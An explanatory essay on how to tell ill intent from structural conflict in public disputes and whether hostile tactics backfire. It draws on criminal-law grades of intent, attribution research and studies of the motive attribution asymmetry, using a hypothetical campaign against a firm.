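# Whether hostile tactics against people without ill intent backfire, and how to tell ill intent from structural conflict

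## The two questions and the terms they need

People in a public dispute often decide how hard to fight based on why they think their opponents act as they do. Campaigners who think a company is knowingly selling something dangerous have less reason to be patient than campaigners who think it has made a mistake, or that its competitors have left it little choice. Psychologists have studied how people read and misread motives. Economists and political scientists have studied how people who wish each other no harm come to oppose each other anyway. Research on protest, persuasion and negotiation examines how hostility affects its targets and onlookers.

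In a hypothetical case, two companies, Firm A and Firm B, are each about to release a product whose safety is disputed. Campaigners want both firms to wait until independent laboratories have run more tests. Firm A releases its product without waiting. The campaigners are furious, and some want to call its managers poisoners and picket their homes.

The campaigners have to work out whether Firm A means harm, and whether treating it as an enemy would help to get the tests done. Knowing the firm's motive could help them predict how its managers would react to hostility, but it isn't enough to settle the choice of tactic, though it is easy to let it. Malicious managers might shrug off insults and respond only to a court order. Decent managers might give in to insults out of shame, or might stop taking the campaigners' calls.

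### Grades of intent

Ill intent means aiming to harm others, or knowingly deceiving or sacrificing them for gain. There are degrees of fault between ill intent and innocent error, and criminal lawyers have distinguished them carefully because punishment depends on them. The *Model Penal Code*, a 1962 model statute that has shaped the criminal law of most American states, defines four guilty states of mind. An error is innocent when none of the four applies.

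| State of mind | Definition, for a harmful result | What it would look like at Firm A |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The harm is the person's conscious object | Managers release the product in order to injure people |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain | Managers want the sales and know that some buyers will fall ill |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct | Managers read their own testers' warning and release anyway |
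| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and isn't, in a gross deviation from reasonable care | Managers never think to ask about long-term effects |
| Innocent error | None of the above | Careful tests miss a fault that nobody had reason to look for |

Purpose and knowledge count as ill intent, but recklessness and negligence don't, no matter how much blame they deserve. Deception can count even if nobody gets hurt. For example, Firm A shows ill intent if it tells buyers that its product passed every test, knowing that it failed one, to make sales.

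Two features of the Code are useful outside a courtroom. First, it assigns a state of mind to each element of an offence separately, so a person can act purposely in one respect and negligently in another. Firm A released its product on purpose, but the campaigners can't infer its attitude to injuries from that. Second, the Code's definition of recklessness includes the word "unjustifiable", which is a value judgment. Firm A and the campaigners could agree on the size of the risk and that the managers knew of it, but still disagree about whether the managers were reckless, because the two sides value the product differently.

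"They knew it was dangerous" can mean that the managers knew people would be hurt, or only that they knew people might be. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the difference with a man shooting at a bird. He is reckless if he fires over someone's head and hits the person, but he acts knowingly if he fires through the person to reach the bird. The study tested whether ordinary Americans make this distinction, using 150 short stories about a man called John. The stories were built on thirty plots, and within each plot only the sentence conveying John's state of mind changed. Each participant read thirty stories. In most of the experiments participants rated how much punishment John deserved, from 0 to 9, and in one they identified his state of mind. Even without the legal definitions, they regularly told purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct apart,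 but they could not reliably separate knowing from reckless conduct. Jury instructions did not fix this when participants set punishments.

The stories stated what John was thinking. Campaigners have no such statement about Firm A, so they will probably do worse than the participants did. They are most likely to blur the distinction that a charge of ill intent depends on.

Self-deception fits the scale badly. At a minimum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a self-deceived person has some motive or emotion that leads her to acquire and keep a false belief despite the evidence, and she may behave as if partly aware of the truth. Suppose a manager at Firm A, with a bonus at stake, has talked herself into believing that the product is safe. Her grade depends on which theory of self-deception is right:

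- On the traditional model, which treats self-deception as lying to oneself, she believes the unwelcome truth and hides it from herself. That looks like knowledge.
- The philosopher Alfred Mele requires no hidden belief and no intention to deceive. Her wishes bias her handling of the evidence, while she consciously believes there is a significant chance that she is wrong. That looks like recklessness.
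- Mele added the condition about a conscious doubt only in 2012, to answer criticism. Without it she may simply have failed to notice a risk she should have noticed, which is negligence.

The *Model Penal Code* treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. A manager who has sincerely convinced herself that the product has no defect therefore doesn't know of the defect, though she may still be reckless or negligent about it. Philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagree about whether someone like her deserves blame. Linehan holds that people must scrutinise the beliefs they act on in proportion to the harm that others might suffer. Levy doubts that self-deceivers are usually aware enough of their biases to control them.

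Organisations make this harder still. The same encyclopedia entry describes how the biologist Robert Trivers blamed "organisational self-deception" at NASA for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA had strong incentives to see the risk from the shuttle's O-ring seals as small, and its safety unit mishandled data that suggested otherwise. Decision-makers gave a biased hearing to people inside the agency who disagreed, and to their evidence. If Firm A works like that, "what did Firm A know?" has no single answer, because an engineer might have known something while the board sincerely believed otherwise.

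A manager who cancels a test to avoid seeing the result is in a different position. *Willful ignorance and self-deception* argues that deliberate ignorance and self-deception are distinct psychological kinds, and that the law, though generally tolerant of ignorance, is much harsher on deliberate ignorance. An excerpt from *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) gives the case of a chief executive who only suspected a fraud, but whose wilful ignorance would be no defence to a charge of aiding it. *The Point of Mens Rea* uses a simple formal model to develop one justification, which is that failing to inquire can show just as much disregard for other people's interests as acting with knowledge. On that reasoning, cancelling the test should be treated almost like knowing the result, even though the manager doesn't know it.

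### Structural conflict and the substitution test

None of these grades explains why Firm A wanted to release early. Its reasons might have little to do with the people in charge. Structural conflict is opposition that comes from the parties' positions, incentives or fears, and that would persist even if well-meaning people took their places.

The definition can also be used as a test. Suppose everyone who runs Firm A were replaced by people who care about customers and don't lie, but who had the same investors, debts, inconclusive evidence and rival about to release. If they would still want to go ahead, the firm's conflict with the campaigners is at least partly structural.

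Opposition of this kind does not require ill will. *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter in CORE Econ's economics textbook, defines a conflict of interest as any situation in which one party can gain more only if another does less well. The definition does not include motive. In the chapter's example, two friends find a $100 note in an empty street. Both would rather share it than destroy it in a fight, but they have opposed interests in how to split it.

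The answer depends on what stays the same when we imagine replacing the people involved. For example, Firm A's managers may have signed a contract that requires their dismissal if they delay. Almost any replacement bound by that contract would release early, but the opposition may disappear if we assume that decent people would have refused to sign it. So anyone who calls a conflict structural should say which parts of the structure they are holding fixed. The answer can also be a matter of degree. If well-meaning replacements would have waited two months and the actual managers didn't wait at all, the managers' position explains some of the haste and the managers themselves explain the rest.

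The test supports a claim about a position, so passing it doesn't clear the people who hold that position. Even if saints in the position of Firm A's managers would also release early, the current managers could be indifferent to whether their customers live. Records of what they knew and did are some evidence of their character. Likewise, proof that one manager is a crook does not establish that removing that manager would change the release date.

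### Tactics, and what counts as backfire

The campaigners have roughly three options. Criticism addresses conduct. For example, they could publish an analysis showing that Firm A's tests lasted six weeks and could not have detected slow-acting harm. Pressure makes a course of action less attractive. They could organise a boycott until the firm submits to independent tests. A hostile tactic treats its target as an enemy, by denouncing their character, threatening them or harassing them. They could post the research director's photograph outside her children's school with the word "murderer" under it.

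Pressure need not be hostile. A boycott leaflet may list the missing tests, or it may call the managers vermin. Criticism can also be severe without being hostile. "Firm A withheld the March results" is a serious accusation about conduct and may infuriate the managers, but it does not judge what sort of people they are.

A tactic backfires when it leaves its user further from the stated aim than a milder available tactic would have. The comparison is with the alternative, and not with how things stood before. If harassment gets the campaigners a one-month delay and a lawsuit would have got them six, the harassment backfired, even though the delay looks like a win. If relations with Firm A get worse but would have got worse under any approach, nothing has backfired. This makes backfire hard to observe, because nobody sees the campaign that the campaigners didn't run. (Backfire in this sense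 is also distinct from the "backfire effect", the claim that correcting a false belief can strengthen it.)

Four outcomes need separate measurement, because a tactic can succeed on one and fail on another:

- **The target's conduct.** Does Firm A withdraw the product, or delay the next one?
- **The target's later cooperation.** Do its managers still share test data and answer letters once the immediate fight is over?
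- **Onlookers' support.** Do newspaper readers, regulators and Firm B's staff move towards the campaigners or away from them?
- **The quality of debate.** Can a scientist with doubts about the product, or about the campaign, still voice them without joining a side?

Firm A might pull the product within a week of the picketing and never speak to the campaigners again. Whether that is a good result depends on the campaigners' goal. It may be if they only wanted to delay one product. If they wanted both firms to test every future product properly, they have probably lost cooperation they needed from Firm A, and Firm B has seen how they treat people.

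### Conflict theory and mistake theory

Scott Alexander's essay *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) divides views about disputes into mistake theory and conflict theory, building on a distinction by a Reddit user called no_bear_so_low. Mistake theorists treat politics as medicine. The state is ill and everyone is a doctor, but the doctors disagree about the diagnosis, so debate is essential and passion is a distraction. Conflict theorists treat politics as war between blocs with different interests. They see debate as similar to asking the boss for a raise, where both sides can make speeches about fairness but power largely decides the outcome. A mistake theorist would send Firm A a better toxicology report, while a conflict theorist would suspect that the firm had already read it, and start organising.

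Alexander thought mistake theory was probably the more helpful view in general, but admitted treating conflict theory too dismissively. Readers also disputed which ideas belonged to which theory. In *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), Alexander reprinted a Tumblr user's objection to classing principal-agent problems (where someone who acts for others has aims of their own) and the alignment of incentives as mistake theory. The user, unknought, argued that these ideas are about people wanting different things, which is what conflict theory must mean if it means anything. Alexander granted the point and called both types caricatures, but still felt that the economics of political self-interest was more "mistake-y", because its practitioners try to redesign the rules of a conflict rather than win it.

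The trouble, I'd suggest to any reader of that exchange,

 is that the contrast bundles together two things: whether the parties' interests really clash, and whether the people on the other side are enemies. Structural conflict without malice has the clash and lacks the enemies, so it has no place in the scheme. If Firm A is racing Firm B, its managers might accept every line of the toxicology report and release anyway, which a mistake theorist would not expect. The caricature conflict theorist would expect it, and would conclude that the managers need crushing. The same slide turns up among people trying to repair the scheme. In a discussion under the title *Mechanism design is, to a large extent, a conflict theory*, one commenter glosses the situations where conflict theory is relevant as those where there really is a "bad guy".

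Alexander came close to the missing case in *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, where he briefly describes "hard" conflict theorists, who trace problems to clashes between comprehensible worldviews rather than to cartoon villains. For example, people who want to end poverty by spreading industrial civilisation clash with people who want to preserve traditional cultures. This clash comes from the parties' beliefs, and other well-meaning people in their place could hold either belief. Structural conflict, by contrast, can divide two managers who agree about everything but work for different firms.

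A later essay, *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, narrows conflict theory to the view that political disagreement comes from material self-interest, and argues that self-interest can't sustain much political action. Someone who earns $1 million a year and would save $50,000 from a tax cut has little selfish reason to campaign for it, because a million other rich people will win or lose the fight whatever that person does. This is a decent argument about mass politics, but it barely applies to Firm A, which decides its own release date and collects the proceeds. The essay makes an exception for actors powerful enough to change the outcome on their own.

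*Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games* gets closer to structural conflict by treating the two theories as bargaining strategies. Parties to a negotiation can enlarge the total benefit and argue over how to divide it. Mistake theorists try to agree on enlarging it first, while conflict theorists try to settle the division first and threaten the total if necessary. Which strategy a party prefers may depend more on when it expects to be in the stronger position than on its view of the world. One commenter found it confusing to define the strategies by the order of bargaining, and preferred to ask how much weight each party puts on the total and on its own share. Both parties can be decent people under either definition.

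The distinction matters for tactics. According to a summary of the framework on LessWrong, a discussion forum, conflict theorists believe that people who fail to cooperate do so on purpose and will therefore respond to punishment, while mistake theorists believe that they fail by accident, so punishment is pointless and may start a feud. If Firm A's conflict with the campaigners is structural, the firm releases early on purpose but without malice. A fine or a boycott could change its calculation. Calling its managers murderers might add to that pressure or undermine it, and we can't tell which from either theory.

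## How people infer character and motive from conduct

The campaigners can't observe why Firm A released early. They can observe that it did, and read what its managers said about it, and from there they have to work backwards. In logical order, the inference has four steps:

1. Observe the act. Firm A released before independent laboratories had run more tests.
2. Judge whether it was intentional.
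3. Estimate how hard circumstances pushed the managers towards it.
4. Infer a motive or a trait from whatever the circumstances don't explain.

The second step is easy for the product release itself, which was clearly deliberate, but harder for the details. Suppose a page of results is missing from Firm A's published safety report. An employee may have removed it, or may have uploaded the wrong file. Psychologists call the tendency to presume that behaviour is deliberate and to underrate accident "intentionality bias". A campaigner with this bias will ask why the firm hid the page before checking whether anyone hid it.

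Most of the research concerns the third step, which people may take out of order. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, review several theories in which observers infer a trait directly from behaviour, correct for circumstances only afterwards, and often skip the correction because it takes effort. In other theories they review, observers misjudge people because they don't know the circumstances or have unrealistic expectations of how people behave. For example, the campaigners may not know that Firm A's lender is about to call in a loan, or they may know about the loan and assume that it wouldn't influence any decent manager.

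### The Castro essays and the quiz game

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short exam answer about Castro's Cuba, supposedly written by a student at another university, and asked them to estimate what the writer really thought. The exam question appeared above the answer. One version told the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, another to criticise it, and a third left the choice open. Readers judged how far the writer would agree with ten statements, and their ratings added up to a total between 10 (strongly against Castro) and 70 (strongly for).

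| Essay | Author chose the side | Exam question set the side |
|---|---|---|
| For Castro | 59.62 | 44.10 |
| Against Castro | 17.38 | 22.87 |

Readers did allow for the exam question. The gap between the two essays was 42 points when the author had a choice of side and 21 when the author had none. But readers still thought that a student with no choice probably believed some of the essay. Jones and Harris concluded that people take account of constraints but perhaps give them less weight than a rational analysis would.

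Readers disagreed more than the averages suggest. Their estimates of the views of the author who had to defend Castro had a variance more than eight times that of any other group. Some readers seem to have taken the essay nearly at face value, while others dismissed it because the question required the author to take that side. So the study doesn't establish that everybody reads belief into forced behaviour, and campaigners might disagree in the same way about Firm A.

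Jones and Harris worried that some readers had missed the exam question or doubted the cover story, so they ran further experiments. In the second, the essay became the opening of a college debate, and some readers first had to write an essay on an assigned side. Readers again tended to infer belief from assigned essays. When a writer's essay for an assigned side was equivocal, readers concluded that the writer really opposed that side. By the same logic, if Firm A's research director gave a lukewarm defence of the early release, people might conclude that she had argued against it.

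Many Labs 2, a large replication project by Klein and colleagues (2018), successfully repeated a later essay study of the same kind, according to FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Participants again inferred the writer's attitude partly from what the writer had produced under constraint. This shows that people make the inference, but not whether they are wrong to make it.

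In the other classic demonstration, Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz (1977) randomly assigned people to ask or answer questions in a quiz. The questioners made up difficult questions that they already knew the answers to. Observers judged the questioners to have more general knowledge than the contestants. The contestants agreed, according to 1cademy's *Quizmaster Study*, a summary drawn from a psychology textbook. Yet the contestants would have had the same advantage in the other role.

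Walker, Christenfeld and Vul's *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist* defends the observers' judgments as reasonable. The defense depends on how much a hard question reveals about the person who asks it. Most people can stump a stranger with questions about their own hobby, and if nearly everyone can, the questions are almost no evidence of how much the asker knows. But they are some evidence if writing a whole set of good ones takes wide knowledge. Assigning roles at random makes the two groups equally knowledgeable on average, though one person in a particular pair may still know more than the other.

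### Three claims that people run together

The pattern in the essay study is called correspondence bias. Observers infer a trait or belief that matches the behaviour, even though they know that circumstances constrained it. One explanation is the fundamental attribution error, a phrase the psychologist Lee Ross coined in 1977. On this view, observers have a mistaken theory of what causes behaviour, in which character counts for too much and circumstances for too little. But the pattern could occur without that mistaken theory. Readers might understand how much an exam question constrains an essay, for instance, but be too distracted to correct their first impression.

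In 1972, Jones and Nisbett proposed the actor–observer asymmetry, in which people attribute their own actions to the situation while observers attribute the same actions to the actor's stable traits. The motive attribution asymmetry is a separate claim about whether people in a conflict attribute each side's actions to love or hatred. *Correspondence Bias*, an essay on a rationality forum, merges the actor–observer asymmetry with the fundamental attribution error, which it defines as overrating disposition in other people and underrating it in ourselves.

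The merger is a problem because the evidence for the actor–observer half is weak. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) summarises Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies from 113 articles. The average asymmetry was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the method, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. After correction for publication bias, the average was zero. Textbooks had called the effect robust and pervasive for decades. Psychologists kept citing a handful of studies that supported it and overlooked many that found no asymmetry or the opposite one.

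The zero is an average of two opposite effects. The asymmetry ran as Jones and Nisbett had predicted for negative events, and the other way for positive ones. Public disputes are mostly about things that at least one side thinks are bad, so the result for negative events is the one that matters to the campaigners. They should expect Firm A's managers to talk more about competition than the campaigners do, at least if the managers regret the early release. If the managers see it as a triumph, they may credit themselves instead.

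*Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence* covers a clearly negative event, a car accident. In the first of its two studies, 360 people imagined either themselves or a stranger driving, in favourable or unfavourable circumstances. The circumstances affected how much people blamed the situation only when they imagined themselves driving, which fits the traditional account. Contrary to that account, how much they blamed the driver's disposition did not depend significantly on who was driving or on the circumstances.

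None of this refutes the fundamental attribution error, because actors and observers would show no asymmetry if both overrated the influence of character on conduct by the same amount.

### How people explain intentional acts

Malle and colleagues suspect that the studies went wrong by classifying every explanation as either person or situation. In their theory, people explain intentional and unintentional behaviour in different ways. Suppose Anne is nervous about her test results because she wants to do well, and studies all night because she wants to do well. The words after "because" are the same, but her wish makes her nervous without her choosing to be, whereas it is her reason for deciding to study.

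People usually explain an intentional act by giving the agent's reasons, the beliefs and desires on which the agent based the decision. Sometimes they cite what led to those reasons, such as upbringing, culture or personality, which Malle and colleagues call the causal history of the reasons. Someone who says that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy doesn't mean that Kim thought "I am lazy, therefore I shouldn't vote". A speaker who gives a reason also chooses whether to cite a belief or a desire, and whether to mark it with a verb such as "thinks" or "wants".

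These choices can change how a decision looks. Firm A's research director might explain, "We released because the tests were good enough." She is citing a belief, but leaving out "we thought" makes it sound like a fact. A campaigner could report the same belief as "They think the tests were good enough", which distances the campaigner from it. The campaigner could also cite a desire ("They wanted the sales") or a causal history ("They're greedy"). In six studies of explanations people gave in their own words, Malle and colleagues found systematic support for three actor–observer asymmetries, one in each of these choices, but no sign of the classic asymmetry.

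"They're greedy" may be the campaigners' most damning option, but it doesn't establish whether the managers meant to cause harm. A greedy manager might know that buyers will fall ill, or might never have considered it. To place the managers on the scale from purpose to innocent error, the campaigners have to find out what the managers believed when they made the decision.

The theory also makes it harder to ask whether Firm A's character or its circumstances caused the release. "Firm B was about to launch" describes the firm's circumstances, but it may also have been the managers' reason. Walker and colleagues describe a related objection by the psychologist John Sabini and colleagues, who argued that a situational pressure can often be redescribed as a disposition. For example, an exam question influences a student who wants to pass, just as Firm B's launch date influences managers who mind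 losing sales. The substitution test avoids this problem because it only requires judging whether well-meaning people would also have minded losing sales, not whether the pressure came from the situation or from the managers themselves.

### Whether the error is an error

An assigned essay is evidence of its writer's beliefs unless everyone who gets the assignment complies. Suppose some fierce opponents of Castro would refuse to defend him, or would write against him regardless. A reader who sees a pro-Castro essay can then rule those people out, and the remaining students are, on average, a little friendlier to Castro than students in general. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers in the classic studies found readers biased because they compared them with a standard that assumes total compliance.

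Their example is a visitor who passes a donation jar in a museum. Let d stand for the visitor's generosity, s for the pressure of the situation and a for the probability of donating. The model adds the two influences together on a scale of log odds:

log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

A visitor with d = 1 donates 73% of the time when nobody is watching (s = 0) and 92% of the time when an attendant is watching (s = 1.5). An observer who sees a donation and knows the pressure can estimate the visitor's generosity with Bayes' rule, which weights each possible level of generosity by how common it is and by how likely it makes a donation under that pressure.

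Suppose generosity (d) in the population follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a visitor donates under no pressure, the observer's best estimate of d rises from 0 to 0.39. If the jar is missing and the visitor gives money anyway (s = −3), it rises to 0.75. If the attendant has just pleaded that the museum may close (s = 3), it rises to only 0.08. The estimate always rises at least a little, as long as some people would have refused.

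To apply this to the Castro essays, Walker and colleagues assumed that 88% of neutral people would write on the side they were assigned. The model then produced the same pattern as the Duke students, with a large gap between the chosen essays and a smaller one between the assigned essays. The second gap would nearly disappear only if compliance exceeded 98%. Participants in an earlier study by Morris and Larrick guessed that 85% of people would comply. The psychologist Steven Sherman had found in 1980 that only about 67% of students complied when told to write in support of a controversial policy.

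An experiment by George Quattrone (1982) also supports the model. Participants read essays about legalising marijuana, learned what the writers thought on the subject, and then estimated how much pressure the experimental situation had put on the writers. Even when a writer already held the view in the essay, participants inferred that there had been pressure to express it. People who habitually overrate character shouldn't make that inference. The Bayesian model predicts it because neither opinions nor assignments fully determine behaviour.

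This is a good defence of the form of the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the Duke students got the right answer. The experimenters made up the exam answer, so there was no real author whose beliefs could prove the students right or wrong. Walker and colleagues chose plausible values for the model and matched the general pattern rather than the exact scores. Their figure of 88% may also be too low for an exam, where a student who refuses the question presumably loses marks. They acknowledge that people could misjudge how strong a particular pressure is and draw false conclusions about character, but they would call that a specific error about a situation, not a fundamental flaw in social reasoning.

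In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an authority figure pressed participants to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. *Misperceiving Negotiation Counterparts* (Morris, Larrick and Su, 1999) describes research in which people who watched a film of the experiment attributed the participants' obedience to sadistic personalities. The viewers may have reasoned soundly from a bad estimate of the pressure, but they still attributed something close to ill intent to people who were doing as they were told. The soundness of the reasoning may not be much comfort to someone who is misjudged in this way.

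### Bargaining position mistaken for personality

Morris and colleagues' own experiments are closer to the campaigners' problem, because the people judging had something at stake and dealt with a real person face to face. The researchers also controlled the circumstances, so they knew what the judges were missing.

In the first of the two main experiments, 376 business students at Stanford and Chicago paired off as recruiter and recruit to negotiate a salary. The researchers gave every recruit another job to fall back on, paying about $85,000 for some and about $70,000 for others. Recruits with the higher fallback salary had to push harder to get a deal worth having. The recruiters didn't know about the fallback salary. After half an hour of bargaining, they rated the recruits on traits they would expect to see again in future dealings.

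They rated recruits with the better fallback as less agreeable, at 3.38 against 3.65 on a five-point scale. They only partly recognized the difference in the recruits' circumstances. On average, they estimated the better fallback at $89,100 and the worse one at $84,040, a difference of about $5,000 when the actual difference was $15,000.

The second experiment, with 210 students, tested where the impression came from. A week beforehand, the students filled in a standard questionnaire about their own personalities. The researchers raised the better fallback by $10,000, and afterwards the recruiters reported how much the recruits had haggled. Haggling depended mainly on the fallback and much less on how agreeable the recruits had rated themselves. But the more a recruit haggled, the more disagreeable the recruiter thought the recruit was (standardised coefficient 0.55), while haggling was only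 weakly related to the recruiter's estimate of the fallback (0.23, short of the usual threshold for significance). This time the recruiters' agreeableness ratings were 3.16 and 3.81.

A recruiter who can't see a recruit's fallback can reasonably treat haggling as some evidence of a difficult character. How strong that evidence is depends on how well character predicts haggling, and here character predicted it much less well than the fallback did. The recruiters misread haggling, the most conspicuous behaviour, but their ratings did pick up some of the recruits' real agreeableness from other cues.

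A second predicted error was less robust. Some recruits knew exactly what their fallback would pay, while others had only an estimate. Recruiters judged the uncertain ones to be more emotionally unstable in the first experiment but not in the second. Morris and colleagues suspect that new questions about "waffling" had made recruiters reluctant to be rude, and report that the effect returned in later work without those questions. Still, the finding about agreeableness is safer to rely on.

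Personality does affect negotiations. Barry and Friedman's *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* found that agreeable and extraverted people are at a disadvantage when bargaining over a fixed sum. In an exercise described in *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, students negotiated with every other member of a small group. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in their scores. But scores depend on skill as well as temperament, and the 46% also depends on how much the negotiators' positions differed. If everyone has the same fallback, it can't explain any of the variation, even if fallbacks strongly affect results. Morris and colleagues made the fallbacks differ by $15,000 or more, so circumstances could account for much of the variation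 in their study.

The recruiters' impressions also affected how they wanted to deal with the recruit. Morris and colleagues asked them to imagine working at the same company as the recruit and getting into a dispute. Recruiters who thought the recruit disagreeable were more inclined to hand the dispute to a third party than to talk it over. Recruiters were also more willing to recommend recruits with the better fallback for one-off deals that call for toughness (3.67 against 2.58). Both decisions would put the recruit in a situation that rewards stubbornness, and so might seem to confirm the first impression. The experiment ended with these decisions and did not test whether that happens.

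Firm A is in something like the position of a recruit with a good offer elsewhere. If it would lose the market by waiting, it would rather release at once than accept most deals with the campaigners. Its managers will therefore turn down most proposals, and will look stubborn to anyone who doesn't know what the firm would lose by waiting. Campaigners who conclude that the managers are impossible to negotiate with may give up on meetings and go to court. There the managers will speak through lawyers and admit nothing, and the campaigners will feel that their judgment was right.

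The experiments support only part of that story. They involved strangers who met once, and the misjudgment was between a quarter and two thirds of a point on a five-point scale. Judging someone disagreeable is also much milder than judging them willing to poison customers. It is closer to suspecting them of dishonesty, and *Underestimating Honesty in Distributive Negotiations* (2026) proposes that negotiators expect less honesty from each other than they get. The campaigners have advantages that the recruiters lacked, such as years of Firm A's past conduct to look at, but they also have more reason to be angry.

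The campaigners most need an estimate of the pressure on Firm A that doesn't come from their feelings about its managers. Walker and Vul tried a method for this in a 2021 experiment on throwing a coin into containers of different sizes. They asked one group to estimate how many people would succeed with each container, and a separate group to judge a thrower's skill from a hit or a miss. The second group's judgments fitted the first group's estimates, as the Bayesian model predicts. The campaigners could describe Firm A's debts, contracts and competition, without naming it, to people who have run similar companies, and ask how many firms in that position would have waited. If the answer is hardly any, they can infer very little from the early release about the people who ordered it.

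## How opposed groups misjudge each other's motives

People who share a quarrel with another group tend to explain both sides' conduct by motives, but attribute kinder motives to their own side. This mistake is more specific than the fundamental attribution error, which is giving character too much weight. The campaigners and their allies have such a quarrel with Firm A, unlike the recruiters who mistook a good fallback for a difficult personality and had no quarrel with the recruits.

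### Love on our side, hatred on theirs

In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014), Waytz, Young and Ginges ran five studies of the tendency for each side in a conflict to explain its own part by love of its group and the other side's part by hatred. They named this the motive attribution asymmetry. In the first study, 285 American Democrats and Republicans rated what motivates either their own party or the opposing party in conflicts between the two. Ratings of empathy, compassion and kindness towards a party's own people made up a "love" score, and ratings of dislike, indifference and hatred towards the other party made up a "hate" score.

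For the next two studies, interviewers asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians both why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel.

| Who gave the ratings | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans (scale 1 to 7) | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis (scale 1 to 4) | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
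| Palestinians (scale 1 to 4) | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

The ratings reverse in every row, although Palestinians saw almost as much hatred as love on their own side. Some participants also had to choose which motive mattered more. According to the paper's *Supporting Information*, 90% of the Israelis who answered chose hatred as the Palestinians' stronger motive, and 83% of the Palestinians chose hatred as the Israelis'.

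Waytz and colleagues call this a bias, by which they mean a tendency to respond in a certain way, not a proven error. Proving an error would require knowing the real motives, and the closest evidence they have is each side's account of its own. By that standard, the two sides made different mistakes. Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27, close to the Palestinians' own rating of 3.29, but underestimated how much Palestinians were motivated by love. Palestinians overrated Israeli hatred by more than a point. This comparison is rough because the Israelis answered by telephone and the Palestinians face to face. It also relies on people to describe their own motives honestly, and few people like to tell an interviewer that their side acts out of hatred.

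People's behaviour may be a better guide to their motives than their own descriptions. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, had football fans and supporters of political parties play a game in which they could pay to benefit their own group, either with or without harming a rival group. Players were generally reluctant to do active harm, which suggests that people overrate their rivals' hatred. But this reluctance did not extend to rival groups that the players opposed on moral grounds. A fight over whether a company is poisoning its customers is probably closer to such a moral conflict than to a football rivalry.

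### What follows from seeing hatred

In the fourth study, Waytz and colleagues asked another 498 Israelis about Palestinian motives and the prospects for peace. Participants who saw more hatred relative to love were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and less willing to vote for a peace deal (−0.15). They were also more inclined to think Palestinians can't change their basic character (0.27).

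These correlations are modest. A correlation of −0.23 means that perceived motives account for about 5% of the variation in willingness to negotiate. It also doesn't show which came first, since people who have already ruled out a deal may justify their refusal by saying the other side hates them. Seeing love in the other side, taken alone, went with slightly less willingness to negotiate (−0.11), perhaps because an opponent who fights out of devotion looks no easier to bargain with than one who fights out of hatred.

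The fifth study tested whether money would change the ratings. Waytz and colleagues asked 331 Democrats and Republicans to rate the opposing party's motives on a seven-point scale, and offered a randomly chosen group a reward for accuracy. The reward lowered ratings of hatred from 5.27 to 4.35 and raised ratings of love from 3.89 to 4.70, so the rewarded participants rated love as a stronger motive than hatred.

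The reward that produced this change was small, a single $12 bonus for the most accurate participant. The researchers measured accuracy against what members of the opposing party had said about their own motives, so a participant could try to win by predicting the other party's flattering account of itself without believing it. Some of the change was probably this kind of prediction. Some may have been a real change in belief, because rewarded participants also became a little more optimistic about reaching a political agreement (3.52 against 3.14) and less convinced that their opponents could never change. They did not become significantly more willing to negotiate.

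The experiment suggests that partisans can describe their opponents more generously if they have a reason to try. Asking them to be understanding may not be enough. In the fourth study, Waytz and colleagues told some Israelis to imagine how a typical Palestinian thinks about the conflict, and others to imagine a typical Palestinian's pain at the death of a loved one. Neither instruction changed how much love or hatred the participants saw.

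Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, repeated the American part of the research and asked whether people who feel threatened show the asymmetry more strongly. They analysed answers from 635 Democrats and Republicans in one study and 641 in another, 500 of whom answered again three months later. The asymmetry appeared each time and was at least as large as in the original. Participants also rated 24 statements about threat, including one that the other party holds too many positions of power.

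Participants who felt more threatened rated the other party worse, but rated their own party about the same. For each standard deviation increase in perceived threat, the other party's love score minus its hate score was 1.17 points lower in the first study and 0.92 points lower in the second. If the same holds for the campaigners, fear of the product will make them think worse of Firm A's managers but no better of themselves.

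Hughes and Stewart measured threat but did not manipulate it, so they can't conclude that threat causes the harsher judgment. The reverse could easily be true, since people who believe a rival party hates them have good reason to feel threatened. Threat at the start did predict judgments of motive three months later, but some lasting trait of the person may explain both. Hughes and Stewart did not preregister the studies (commit publicly to their analysis in advance). They collected the data in December 2018 and between May and August 2019, and American partisans may have changed since then.

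### More stupid than evil

Opponents may see mainly hatred in each other, but *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* (Hartman, Hester and Gray, 2022) found that they consider each other more unintelligent than immoral. The paper reports four studies with 1,660 American participants, who rated from 1 to 7 how well twelve insults described each political side. Six insults concerned intelligence, such as "illogical" and "can't be reasoned with", and six concerned morality, such as "have bad intentions" and "willing to harm others".

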